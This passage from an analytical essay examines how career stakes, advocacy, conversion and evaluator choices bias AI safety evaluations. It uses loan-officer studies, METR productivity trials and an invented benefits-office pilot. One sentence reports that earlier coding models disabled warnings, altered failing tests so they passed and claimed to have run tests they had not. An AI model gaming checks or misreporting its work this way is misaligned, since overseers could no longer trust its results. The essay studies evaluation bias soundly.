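Officers at the bank had a career incentive to act this way. An officer who downgraded a business in the third year went on to manage about 15 percent fewer businesses. If a successor exposed the bad news instead, the damage to the original officer's career was two to four times as large. New officers suffered no penalty for reporting bad news in their first six months, because nobody blamed them for the bad news.

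These figures suggest a rough correction to the invented example. The break-even chance of exposure is the loss from admitting a fault divided by the loss from being caught, both measured against a clean record. In the example, those losses were 0.476 and 0.643, which gives 74 percent. At the bank, the loss from being caught was two to four times the loss from admitting, so a champion would gain by keeping quiet only if the chance of exposure was below a threshold of between 25 and 50 percent. An organization that rarely rechecks its systems would still struggle to make exposure that likely.

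The pattern was stronger among the officers most like champions, those who had arranged more of the lending themselves. It was absent among the oldest quarter of officers. Both findings fit the model, since an established officer's reputation depends less on one borrower.

A loan default, however, is easier to recognize than an AI safety fault. *Costs of Job Rotation*, another study of mandatory rotation among loan officers, points out that when information is hard to verify, the bank can't tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame. Officers may then put in less effort, and performance suffers. The same problem could arise between an AI champion and her successor when people disagree about whether the system has a safety fault.

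### Credit for using AI

Champions have more to lose by admitting a fault when their employer rewards AI adoption. In the invented example, suppose a successful launch also brings a promotion worth 0.2 on the same scale. If the champion loses the promotion when someone exposes the fault, the break-even chance of exposure rises from 74 to 80 percent. If she keeps it, she does better by staying silent even when exposure is certain, because 0.2 is more than the 0.17 she would get by admitting the fault. The timing of the reward may therefore matter as much as its size, since a launch bonus arrives within months and evidence of harm can take years.

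Employers have been adding such rewards. In July 2026 the trade press reported that companies were linking AI skills to promotion and performance (Tilo, 2026, *AI skills now linked to promotion and performance at work*). The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades its employees on AI but doesn't count time saved toward the grade, which removes one easy way to claim success (Stoller, 2026, *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*). Employees still have a reason to be seen as good with AI. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) describes research in which some workers exaggerated their AI skills because they feared losing their jobs.

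A company's AI policy can give some staff a reason to keep quiet about faults and others a reason to report them. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling staff that performance reviews would include questions about AI use. It also told teams to show why AI could not do the work before they asked for more people or resources. The first rule may make an employee hesitate to report that a tool is unreliable, while the second gives a manager who wants to hire a reason to find fault with AI. Publishing such a policy also means its author would disappoint more people if AI fell short, which is the position Campbell warned about.

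The best measurements of how staff respond come from a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to each send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that many more people tried the assistant after the rule took effect. But the number of queries per person clustered at the target, and 31 percent of queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

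The company later cut the target to 100, at different times in different branches, which let the researchers estimate the effect. Total queries fell by 30 percent, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the drop. Other work queries changed only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7 percent, so padding the count had probably been taking up useful time.

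A champion at that company could have cited about a million queries a month as evidence that staff valued the assistant, and she might have believed it. Gong and colleagues measured padded use, not hidden faults, so the link to safety is an inference. The inference is plausible because an employee who has to meet a usage target can't easily respond to a suspected fault by using the tool less.

### Judgments that nobody else will see

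The reputation model assumes that the champion knows the truth and misreports it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people given a role still privately know the truth.

In their second experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a fictitious company, and an agent for each. All four read the same information. The buyer and seller put a value on the company, and their agents either endorsed that value or suggested another. Each agent then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenters would see. The experimenters asked the agents to be as impartial as possible, and an agent whose figure came within $3 million of an expert panel's earned an extra $3.

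The experts valued the company at $14 million. In private, sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The researchers had given some agents a flat fee, some a share in the outcome, and some a chance of future business from their client. These differences in pay had no significant effect on the private valuations. Even agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, leaned toward their clients.

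The agents knew their role had affected them, but they greatly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Those estimates add up to about $1 million, but the gap between the two groups' figures was nearly $8 million.

In a third experiment, the researchers paid every agent the same flat fee. Some agents never met their clients, and others spent a few minutes getting to know them. The private valuations again differed by role, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million, and meeting the client made no significant difference. When the researchers offered the agents a bet that their figure was within $1.5 million of the experts', 57 percent took it, but only 25 percent of the figures were that close.

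Professional auditors showed a smaller effect. In the first experiment, 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms judged five cases designed to be difficult. Those who imagined that the company under audit had hired them approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors had good reason to be on guard against bias, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". But their valuations of the accounts did not differ significantly between the two roles, and their answers had no real consequences.

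The experiments have other limits. Three dollars is a small reward for accuracy. The researchers divided only 56 agents among the three pay arrangements, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of money. Agents had also just read their client's valuation, which may have anchored their own, although the effect of role remained after the researchers accounted for this. Still, an agent had no reputation to protect in a private report and could earn money by being right. The reputation model does not explain bias under those conditions.

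*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Advocacy alone may compromise an AI champion in this way. After months of making the case for the fraud model, she could give an honest private opinion that is still too favorable, and a bonus for accuracy might not correct it.

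### Telling concealment from sincere bias

A champion who conceals a fault would privately expect worse results than she reports, while a sincerely biased one would expect the favorable results she reports. Suppose the manager reports that the fraud model makes one serious error in 10,000 loans. Before an outside team retests it, her agency asks her for a sealed forecast of the result and offers a reward for accuracy. If she forecasts one error in 1,000 and the team finds that rate, she knew more than she reported. If she forecasts one in 10,000, she probably believed her report, though she may have been biased or mistaken.

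Champions who conceal faults should also disclose more of them when they are more likely to be caught. The loan officers became more accurate as the third year went on. A sincere belief should not change because a successor is coming, so this suggests that they had known about the problems or could have found them easily. An agency with many AI projects could randomly choose half of its champions, tell them before they report that outsiders will retest their systems, and see whether they disclose more faults than the others. But a champion who expects a retest may also look harder for faults, so extra disclosures would not prove that she had been hiding anything.

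The two explanations also predict different effects from sharing information. A champion can't conceal test results that her superiors have already seen, but she can still read them generously, as the students in the experiments by Schultze and colleagues did when everyone had the same reports. *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) reports experiments in which unequal information played a key part in when people escalated. That supports the reputation model for decisions about continuing a project. Giving superiors the raw results should therefore reduce concealment but leave much of the sincere bias in place.

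None of these comparisons would detect a champion who avoided running the test. She would have nothing to admit before a retest, and her sealed forecast would match her report.

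## What does becoming a convert to AI do to a person's judgment of it?

Some champions favor AI because using it changed their minds, and they have no earlier decision to defend or promise of success to keep. These converts usually moved from doubt or indifference to strong belief after a striking personal experience. No study appears to have tested whether converts judge AI systems more favorably than other people do, but there is reason to suspect it from research on other kinds of belief and from a trial in which programmers misjudged how much AI was helping them. Even an unbiased convert may misjudge the risk of rare failures, because hundreds of good experiences provide little evidence about them.

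### What converts describe

Most of the detailed accounts come from programmers. Fatih Arslan, who had used much the same text editor for almost 23 years, thought AI was "overhyped and unrealistic". In *I was wrong about AI Coding* (2025), he describes asking a friend for anything that might change his mind. The friend spent ten minutes showing him how he had used Cursor, an AI code editor, to fix a problem that would otherwise have taken a day or two. Better examples followed over the next few months, and Arslan started looking for an excuse to try the tools himself.

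W. Phillip Moore says in *From AI Skeptic to AI Convert* (2026) that in three months he went from "a hardcore anti-AI skeptic" who wrote almost every line of his code himself to someone who had more or less decided to stop writing code. He also describes the concerns he still had about AI.

In March 2026, Chris Wellons was writing code by hand only for fun. He explains in *2026 has been the most pivotal year in my career* (2026) that the remaining problems are mainly "steering problems", meaning that when the code is wrong, the AI probably didn't understand what he needed. That may well be true of his projects, but a safety reviewer who reasoned the same way would blame users for many of the system's failures.

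Max Woolf (2026) was more guarded. In *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail*, he complains about posts that support big claims with "vague anecdata". He tried Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in November 2025, partly because his coworkers were curious about it. He began with small programs that collected data about YouTube videos and ended up rebuilding much of scikit-learn, a large machine-learning library, in another programming language. His trial was a better test than a friend's demonstration because each project was harder than the last, which gave the tool many chances to fail.

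Executives are having similar experiences. The head of a nonprofit, a former engineer who hadn't had time to code for years, wrote on the blog The Roots of Progress that he and others were "intoxicated" by their new productivity. He wrote that the same was happening to the chief executives of technology companies. He doesn't say he was ever a skeptic, but chief executives can approve a system for a whole company, so their enthusiasm matters more than a programmer's.

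People who tried a tool and were unimpressed seldom write about it, so these accounts can't show how common conversion is. Nearly all of them are also about usefulness, and none of these writers set out to judge whether a system was safe for other people.

### How conversion could bias a verdict

The demonstration Arslan saw is excellent evidence that the tool can fix a certain kind of bug but poor evidence of how often it gets such bugs wrong, especially as the friend chose the example. A convert might still give it more weight than a table of error rates. Research on persuasion offers mixed support for this worry. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson's 1982 review found that vivid wording made little difference in most experiments, although single cases did tend to outweigh statistics. A 1997 meta-analysis by Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss found that statistics persuaded people slightly better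 than stories did. In most of this research, however, people read about somebody else's experience, and a convert's own may be more persuasive.

Converts may also value AI more because they worked hard to learn it, an effect psychologists call effort justification. In Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills's classic 1959 experiment, female students who had to read embarrassing sexual material aloud to join a discussion group later rated a dull discussion more highly than those who had an easy test or none. Writing good instructions for an AI is a skill, as Wellons points out, and someone who spent months acquiring it might not want to hear that the time was wasted. But skilled users also get better results from AI, which would raise their opinion of it without any bias. Effort also can't explain a change of mind that began with a ten-minute demonstration over lunch.

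Third, speaking up for AI may strengthen a convert's belief in it. In the essay experiment by Vaidis and colleagues, people's opinions seemed to shift when they argued against them, whether or not they felt they had a choice. The agents in the company-valuation experiments leaned toward their clients after a short time in the role. Converts who publish a post usually already believe what they are arguing, so their belief may have less room to grow. But the post makes it harder for them to back down later, which puts them in much the same position as Campbell's trapped administrator.

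*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, tells the story of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who predicted that a flood would strike on December 21, 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when no flood came, the believers became more convinced and started recruiting others, which they had previously avoided. Readers might infer from this that AI converts will promote AI more strongly after a failure.

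*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) draws on newly opened archives and concludes that the book's story is mostly wrong. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date. One leading member, Charles Laughead, had sent out two press releases and lost his job at a university health center for trying to convert student patients. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted and the group broke up. The researchers had also interfered. One of them, Riecken, posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax. Kelly adds that other scholars who studied groups with failed prophecies generally did not find the pattern the book describes.

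The historian Aaron Gulyas, interviewed for The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, pointed out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general, and he doubted that the book's flaws weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly thinks. He is probably right about the theory, which has since been tested in many experiments. But the book can't support a prediction about AI converts. For decades, scholars gave this one memorable case more weight than several duller studies that contradicted it, and people worry that converts will make the same mistake.

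The best evidence for any of these routes concerns checking. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people work on two flight-simulation tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability had stayed constant, and about four fifths when it had varied. People whose only task was to watch the system caught most failures in both cases. A busy reviewer who has seen an AI system perform steadily for months is therefore likely to miss some of its errors.

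Dan Luu, a software engineer, jokes about the same tendency in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. When an AI agent does something that would get a person fired at once, he responds by starting a thousand more agents. Anyone who relies on a system may start checking it less, and converts tend to rely on it more.

### Developers who believed they were faster

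The clearest measurement of how people misjudge AI from their own experience comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, mostly an hour or two long, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then chose at random which tasks they could use AI on.

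The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing the work they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. In fact, the tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. For a task that would take an hour without AI, a typical developer thought it took 48 minutes with AI when it took about 71.

The measured slowdown is now out of date. It came from 16 people using early 2025 tools on projects they knew very well, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. Even at the time, METR (2025) thought the more reliable lesson was that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI". Arslan became a convert at about the same time. His friend may have saved a day or two, but the trial shows that people can sincerely report saving time when the tools actually slowed them down.

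A second trial started in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18 percent for the returning developers (with an interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase) and by 4 percent for new recruits (from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase). METR considers both figures unreliable and believes the real gains were probably larger.

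METR had trouble comparing work done with and without AI because the people who liked AI most were no longer willing to work without it. Some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation. An organization evaluating a popular tool could have the same difficulty, because its converts won't work without the tool for comparison and everyone else may be doing different work.

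METR then surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, asking separately how AI changed the speed and the value of their work (METR, May 2026). A researcher might use AI to make a chart in an hour instead of two days, even if the chart matters little to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question's wording.

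Seven people put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two of the questions. METR looked at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gain. It doubted claims made by two others. One person did seem to be getting a lot done, though more in quantity than in value, and METR had too little information about the remaining two.

METR's staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. METR leans toward the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and adjusted their estimates. If so, knowing about a bias can help, although it did not help the economics class that had just studied sunk costs. But the staff may also have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

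These studies were all about productivity, so applying them to safety is an inference. It seems a fair one, since developers can time their work and still misjudge their speed, and they have no comparable way to measure harm that shows up months later in someone else's life.

### Twelve times faster or twice as fast?

In October 2026, staff at Anthropic reported that its most capable internal model was making them about 12 times faster at their own work. They answered informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, by reacting with emoji (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR, which was then studying the company from the inside, treated the polls as "very loose evidence". Colleagues on Slack can see who voted for what, so some staff may have been reluctant to give a low number, though nobody has shown that this happened.

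METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Brinsa, METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The staff polls were about how fast people work, while METR's estimate was about how fast models improve, which also depends on computing power. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week still has to wait for it to run. The sixfold gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the staff exaggerated by that much.

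Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster software must improve to double the rate of total AI progress. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power for training. If software normally supplies between half and two thirds of progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the estimates are uncertain.

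Improving the software takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that research output grows with

√(labor × experimental computing).

With the same computing power for experiments, doubling the output requires four times the labor, and tripling it requires nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra raises the estimate to around 10, close to the staff's 12.

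So the polls could be roughly right. But the agreement only weakly supports them, because the result depends heavily on the weight the formula gives to labor. If software is improving 2.5 times as fast, researchers need to be about 3.7 times as productive with a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and about 21 times as productive with a weight of 0.3.

Earlier productivity reports from Anthropic's staff also drew doubts. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a median reported gain of 2x for one model in February 2026 and an average of 4x for its successor, Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique from an AI safety nonprofit, explains that a 4x gain would mean the company was indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, meetings and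 thinking included. The critique's author thought that very unlikely. Employees who report their gains by clicking an emoji probably have something looser in mind, such as how quickly they finished a piece of code.

Records of work can provide a partial check. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from this that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with it.

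Even an accurate figure for speed would not show whether the system is safe. METR (2026) objected to a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, saying that such results provide little evidence about the overall level of risk.

### What 500 good sessions can rule out

Suppose a convert has used a system 500 times and it has never done anything harmful. If each session fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n sessions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with such a record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

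(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

For 500 sessions, the limit is 3/500, or 0.6 percent. The convert can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 50, but not 1 in 200. If the lending agency's fraud model made serious errors on 0.6 percent of loans, it would wrong 6,000 borrowers in a year of a million loans.

The rule assumes that users notice every failure, which favors the convert. If they notice only one in four, the limit is four times as high, or 2.4 percent after 500 sessions. As people come to trust a system and check it less, each apparently clean session is weaker evidence that the system is reliable, but their confidence keeps growing.

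The rule also assumes that past sessions resemble future ones. Converts tend to learn what a tool is good at and give it more of that work. Some developers in METR's second trial said they now chose different kinds of tasks to suit AI agents. Five hundred sessions on well-chosen tasks provide little evidence of how the same system will perform when an agency runs it on every case, including the unusual ones.

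All of this can be true even if the convert is unbiased. Someone who had always doubted AI would learn no more from the same 500 sessions.

### What converts get right

Many of the conversions happened when the tools really had improved. *November Inflection* (2026), on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, dates an important change to November 2025 and gives much of the credit to Opus 4.5, which came out that month. It quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought that small improvements had carried the models across "an invisible capability line". The shift in METR's trials from a slowdown to a probable speed-up also suggests that the tools improved. If the reasons were only psychological, so many people probably wouldn't have converted within a few months of each other, although enthusiasm can also spread between programmers.

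Some skeptics were slower to notice the speed-up from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) points out that METR's team had not expected Anthropic to speed up substantially. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Both had good reasons to distrust what staff said about their own productivity, but both seem to have underestimated the speed-up. Replacing a convert with a committed doubter could therefore exchange one error for another. The doubter can also make too much of a single failure. One failure in 500 sessions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 10,000 to about one in 100.

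Converts often know a system's faults better than anyone. *Coding Is No Longer My Main Skill* (2026) reports that earlier models, when stuck, switched off automatic warnings, altered failing tests so that they passed, and claimed to have run tests they had not run. Its author considers the newer models quite proficient but still prone to "hacky shortcuts", and still reviews their code. Someone who had refused to use the tools would not know to look for a faked test. A person can also be a convert on one question without becoming one on all of them. In *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?*, the reluctant adopter Avdi Grimm calls AI mind-bogglingly effective for writing code but leaves open the question of its effects on the environment, politics and labor.

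Former skeptics have also changed their minds at least once in response to evidence, which lifelong enthusiasts may never have done. But that evidence was favorable to AI, and it usually came with a tool that made their own work easier. A safety evaluator has to be able to change back when the evidence is unfavorable and the harm falls on someone else. Nobody seems to have followed converts long enough to find out how many can do this.

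## Where in a safety evaluation can a stake change the result?

A stake can change the result at almost every step of a safety evaluation, from the list of harms to the wording of the report, even if nobody falsifies a number. The risk is greatest when the evaluator makes choices after seeing the results, and it grows when a bad result would bring delay or extra supervision.

Suppose a benefits office tries an AI system that summarizes claimants' files for the caseworkers who decide their claims. The office will adopt the system only if at most 2.5 percent of its summaries contain an error. The manager who brought the system in also runs the pilot. Caseworkers check 400 summaries against the files and find errors in 24, or 6 percent.

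The manager notices that 12 of the errors were in the first 100 summaries, when staff were still learning to use the system, so she excludes those summaries. That leaves 12 errors in 300, or 4 percent. She then checks those 12 and finds that in 6 of them the caseworker had uploaded the wrong pages. She relabels those 6 as user error, which leaves 6 in 300, or 2 percent, and the system passes. She didn't falsify any figures, and both of her reasons may be true.

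### Choices before the test

The manager's checklist is for checking whether each statement in a summary is correct. A summary that leaves out a letter from the claimant's doctor would pass, although the claimant could lose the benefit because of the omission. The manager can defend the checklist, because a caseworker can verify a statement in a minute but has to read the whole file to find an omission. Anyone who compares the checklist with the reasons claimants give when they appeal will see what the checklist misses.

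She also decides which files to test. Suppose 80 of the 400 files were complicated claims with several medical reports, and the system got 16 of those wrong but only 8 of the 320 simple ones. If she had chosen 20 complicated files and 380 simple ones, she could have expected 13 or 14 errors from the same system, or about 3.4 percent. Starting with simple files is sensible when a system is new, but the office's caseload figures would show that the sample was easier than the real work.

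The date of a test can matter as much as the choice of files. Hertzberg and colleagues cite research finding that pension fund managers sold losing stocks before their annual evaluations, and that money market fund managers moved into safe investments around their disclosure dates. Similarly, a pilot run in a quiet month could make an AI system look safer than it is.

Then the manager needs something to compare the system with. If caseworkers' summaries are wrong 8 percent of the time, a system with a 6 percent error rate is an improvement. But the 8 percent might have been measured during a staff shortage, or in an old audit that counted omissions as errors when her checklist does not. She may have no better record to use. A reader can spot the problem only if she gives the date of the earlier figure and the rules used to count errors.

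### Choices once the errors come in

Labeling wrong pages as user error is fair if the office is asking whether the vendor built a good model, since the model correctly summarized the pages it received. But if the office is asking whether the system is safe to use, the 6 errors should count, because caseworkers will keep uploading wrong pages and claimants will bear the consequences.

Other organizations have improved their figures by relabeling. Hertzberg and colleagues mention evidence from 1974 and 1998 that police classified offenses as less serious than they were, which made crime look less common. Labels that depend on judgment leave the most room for this. The loan officers in Argentina had wide latitude in rating risk partly because nobody could verify their opinion of whether a borrower's managers were competent and trustworthy.

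In the benefits office, the caseworkers' original labels would reveal the change if the manager kept them. A developer who designs the outcome measure may not need to relabel anything, because the measure can favor whatever the system does well.

The 2.5 percent limit can also change. After seeing a result of 4 percent, the manager could argue that 5 percent is more realistic. She might be right, since nobody knew before the pilot what error rate was achievable. Dated drafts would show whether the limit or the result came first.

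Even with a fixed limit, an office must decide what counts as meeting it, as AI developers must with their own thresholds. If the limit is 2.5 percent and 6 of 300 summaries are wrong, the measured rate is 2 percent, and the system passes if the office compares that rate with the limit. But the true rate could be as high as 3.9 percent at 95 percent confidence, so the system fails if the office requires 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below the limit. Under that standard, the office could accept at most 2 errors in 300. An office could reasonably adopt either standard.

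A manager with a stake in the result can also affect it by choosing when to stop testing. Stopping early can look like good management, because every check takes up a caseworker's time. Suppose the system's true error rate is 4 percent, and it passes if no more than 2.5 percent of the summaries checked have errors. If the office commits to checking 400 summaries, the system has about a 7 percent chance of passing. If the manager instead looks at the running total after every 100 summaries and stops as soon as the error rate is within the limit, that chance rises to about 32 percent. A test that was supposed to cover 400 summaries but ended at 100 or 200 would be a sign of this.

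The manager also chose to recheck only the 12 summaries that caseworkers had marked as wrong, not the 288 they had passed. If the caseworkers had missed 6 errors among those 288, about 2 percent, a full recheck would have brought the number of errors back to 12. Rechecking everything would have taken weeks, so her choice is understandable. Anyone reading the review log could see that she rechecked only the failures.

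Testing the system again after a repair has a similar problem. If the vendor corrects the 24 errors and the office reruns the same 400 files, the new score partly measures how well the vendor fixed mistakes it already knew about. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes and revises personalized content, barred its researchers from tuning a later version on the formal test set once they had revealed it and then presenting the same set as independent evidence. The researchers also limited how many times they could modify the system and kept every failed attempt.

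Finally, the manager writes the report. Her superiors want one number, so she reports a 2 percent error rate in 300 summaries and puts the exclusions in an appendix, or doesn't mention them. A reader who knows only about the 300 has no reason to ask about the other 100. But the system's log would show 400 summaries, and a mismatch like that is probably the easiest clue for an outsider to find.

### When a bad grade brings costs

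The manager had a stake in the pilot because she had backed the system. But an evaluator who never promoted a system can also have a stake in the result if a bad grade would create trouble for her.

Banks have long had this problem with loans. Community Banking Connections' *The Importance of Loan Risk Rating Systems* advises banks to put every poorly rated loan on a watch list that management and the board discuss frequently. The bank in Argentina often moved a business that was more than 30 days behind on its interest to a different manager, who specialized in restructuring and foreclosure. A lender who rates a borrower risky may therefore have to explain the loan to superiors or hand over the customer.

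*Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examined commercial lending decisions at an organization that tried to limit escalation of commitment by monitoring its decision makers more closely and sometimes replacing them. Both measures reduced escalation. But when they faced intervention, some lenders resisted downgrading borrowers and increased their commitment to them. The researchers called this "intervention avoidance".

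Unlike Staw's students, these lenders were making real decisions. The drawback is that a lender who refused to downgrade a borrower may have had good reasons to expect a recovery. Still, the finding fits the behavior of the loan officers in Argentina. McNamara and colleagues add that measures meant to help the organization can discourage honest ratings.

The same incentive should arise wherever crossing a threshold brings safeguards or delay. Suppose the benefits office handles 50,000 files a year. An error rate of 2.5 percent would produce 1,250 wrong summaries and a rate of 2.75 percent would produce 1,375, which are fairly similar outcomes for claimants. But in a test of 400 summaries, 10 errors would let the office start using the system at once, while 11 might mean a six-month wait, so relabeling one summary could avoid the delay.

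If many offices ran the same test, avoidance would produce a cluster of results at 10 errors and a shortage at 11. Queries at the medical-device company clustered similarly at the monthly target. But a report of exactly 10 errors from one office isn't enough to show avoidance, because the office may actually have found 10.

Even an evaluator with no enthusiasm for AI can have a stake in the result. A US official with a backlog of claims, for example, could prefer to avoid the "high-impact" label because of the extra work it brings.

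Avoidance makes safeguards less effective, but it doesn't necessarily make them a bad idea. Suppose 100 offices have systems above the limit, all equally harmful, and that intervention halves the harm at every office that admits the problem. A share h of the offices hide it and, like some of the lenders, commit more heavily, which raises the harm there by half. Compared with having no intervention at all, total harm is

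0.5 × (1 − h) + 1.5 × h = 0.5 + h.

Intervention therefore reduces harm as long as fewer than half of the offices hide the problem. If 30 of them do, harm falls by 20 percent. But the number of offices reporting a failed test falls by 30 percent, so anyone who judged the policy by those reports would overestimate its benefit.

This arithmetic also suggests that harsher consequences for a bad grade can backfire. A longer delay may prevent more harm at offices that admit a problem, but it gives other offices more reason to hide theirs.

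### Judgment calls before and after the results

Someone could object that every evaluation needs judgment calls, so it is unfair to treat the manager's choices as signs of bias. Keeping the first 100 summaries would have been a choice too. She also has some evidence for her explanation. If the 24 errors had fallen at random among the 400 summaries, the chance of finding 12 or more in the first 100 would be less than 1 percent, so something probably did go wrong early on. (Whether those errors should count is another matter, since every office that adopts the system later may have the same trouble with its own first 100.)

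Evaluators can't avoid judgment, but it matters a great deal whether they exercise it before or after they see the results. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 4 percent throughout a test of 400 summaries. If the manager decides in advance to drop the first 100, the measured error rate on the remaining 300 will still average 4 percent. If she waits for the results and then drops whichever batch of 100 went worst, the average falls to 3.3 percent. She could probably find a reason to drop any batch, such as new staff in the first, a software update in the second or a holiday in the third.

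*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) examined how often psychologists would find an effect that did not exist. They nominally accepted a 5 percent risk of this, but with undisclosed freedom in how they collected, analyzed and reported data, they were in many cases more likely to find a false effect than to correctly find none. An AI champion usually hopes to find no problem, rather than an effect, but the same freedom can help produce that result too.

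In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), the same three researchers recalled that they and many colleagues had readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to get a significant result. Everyone knew this was wrong, but thought it was about as wrong as jaywalking. The three decided to write the 2011 article when their simulations showed that it was more like robbing a bank. A champion who drops 100 early summaries could be just as untroubled, so her openness about it wouldn't show that dropping them was harmless.

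The usual protection is preregistration, in which researchers record their questions, methods and rules of analysis before they see the results. Readers can then tell predictions from explanations devised afterwards. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, recommends preregistration for AI research, where publication venues did not require it. It also notes that researchers in other fields who preregistered their work reported more stress and longer projects, but still recommended the practice overall.

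AI systems give an evaluator even more choices than the benefits office example suggests. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the model, the wording of prompts, the settings that control how random the answers are, and what to report. It warns that researchers can, deliberately or inadvertently, search through these options until they get the result they want. An evaluator who tries a new prompt after each failed test may believe they are learning to use the system properly.

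*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The study concerns scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps. Its researchers found that the choice of scoring method alone could make a scaffold appear to affect safety, or reverse the apparent effect. A champion who saw the results under each scoring method before choosing one could therefore pick the method that gave the conclusion they wanted.

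No plan can cover everything. If a scanner breaks during the pilot and 30 files come out blank, dropping them may be right even though nobody planned for it. The manager can report the result with and without them.

Researchers call a larger version of this a specification curve, in which they repeat the analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices and see whether the conclusion holds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* used 18 combinations for its main analysis and 384 for a more exploratory one. For the benefits office, four are enough to show the problem:

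| Early summaries | Wrong pages | Errors | Error rate | Within the 2.5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Counted as errors | 24 of 400 | 6% | No |
| Kept | 6 relabeled as user error | 18 of 400 | 4.5% | No |
| Dropped | Counted as errors | 12 of 300 | 4% | No |
| Dropped | 6 relabeled as user error | 6 of 300 | 2% | Yes |

The system passes in only one of the four cases, which the manager's report of a 2 percent error rate would not reveal.

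But preregistration and a table of alternatives would do little about the choices made before the test. The manager could write an easy sample, a narrow checklist and a flattering comparison into her plan and then follow it exactly. All four rows of the table use the same checklist, so none of them counts a summary that left out the doctor's letter as an error. Publishing the plan would at least let outsiders object to the checklist before anyone had a result to defend.

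## How much kinder are the grades that insiders give?

In the invented benefits office, the manager's choices cut the measured error rate from 6 percent to 2 percent. Nobody seems to have measured how much real AI champions change their results, but researchers in other fields have compared insiders' evaluations with independent ones. In education, studies that a program's developer ran or paid for reported effects about 1.7 times as large as independent studies of the same program did. Research on crime prevention, psychotherapy, medicine and banking mostly finds gaps in the same direction. The gaps vary a lot in size, and bias may not fully explain them.

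### The developer effect in education

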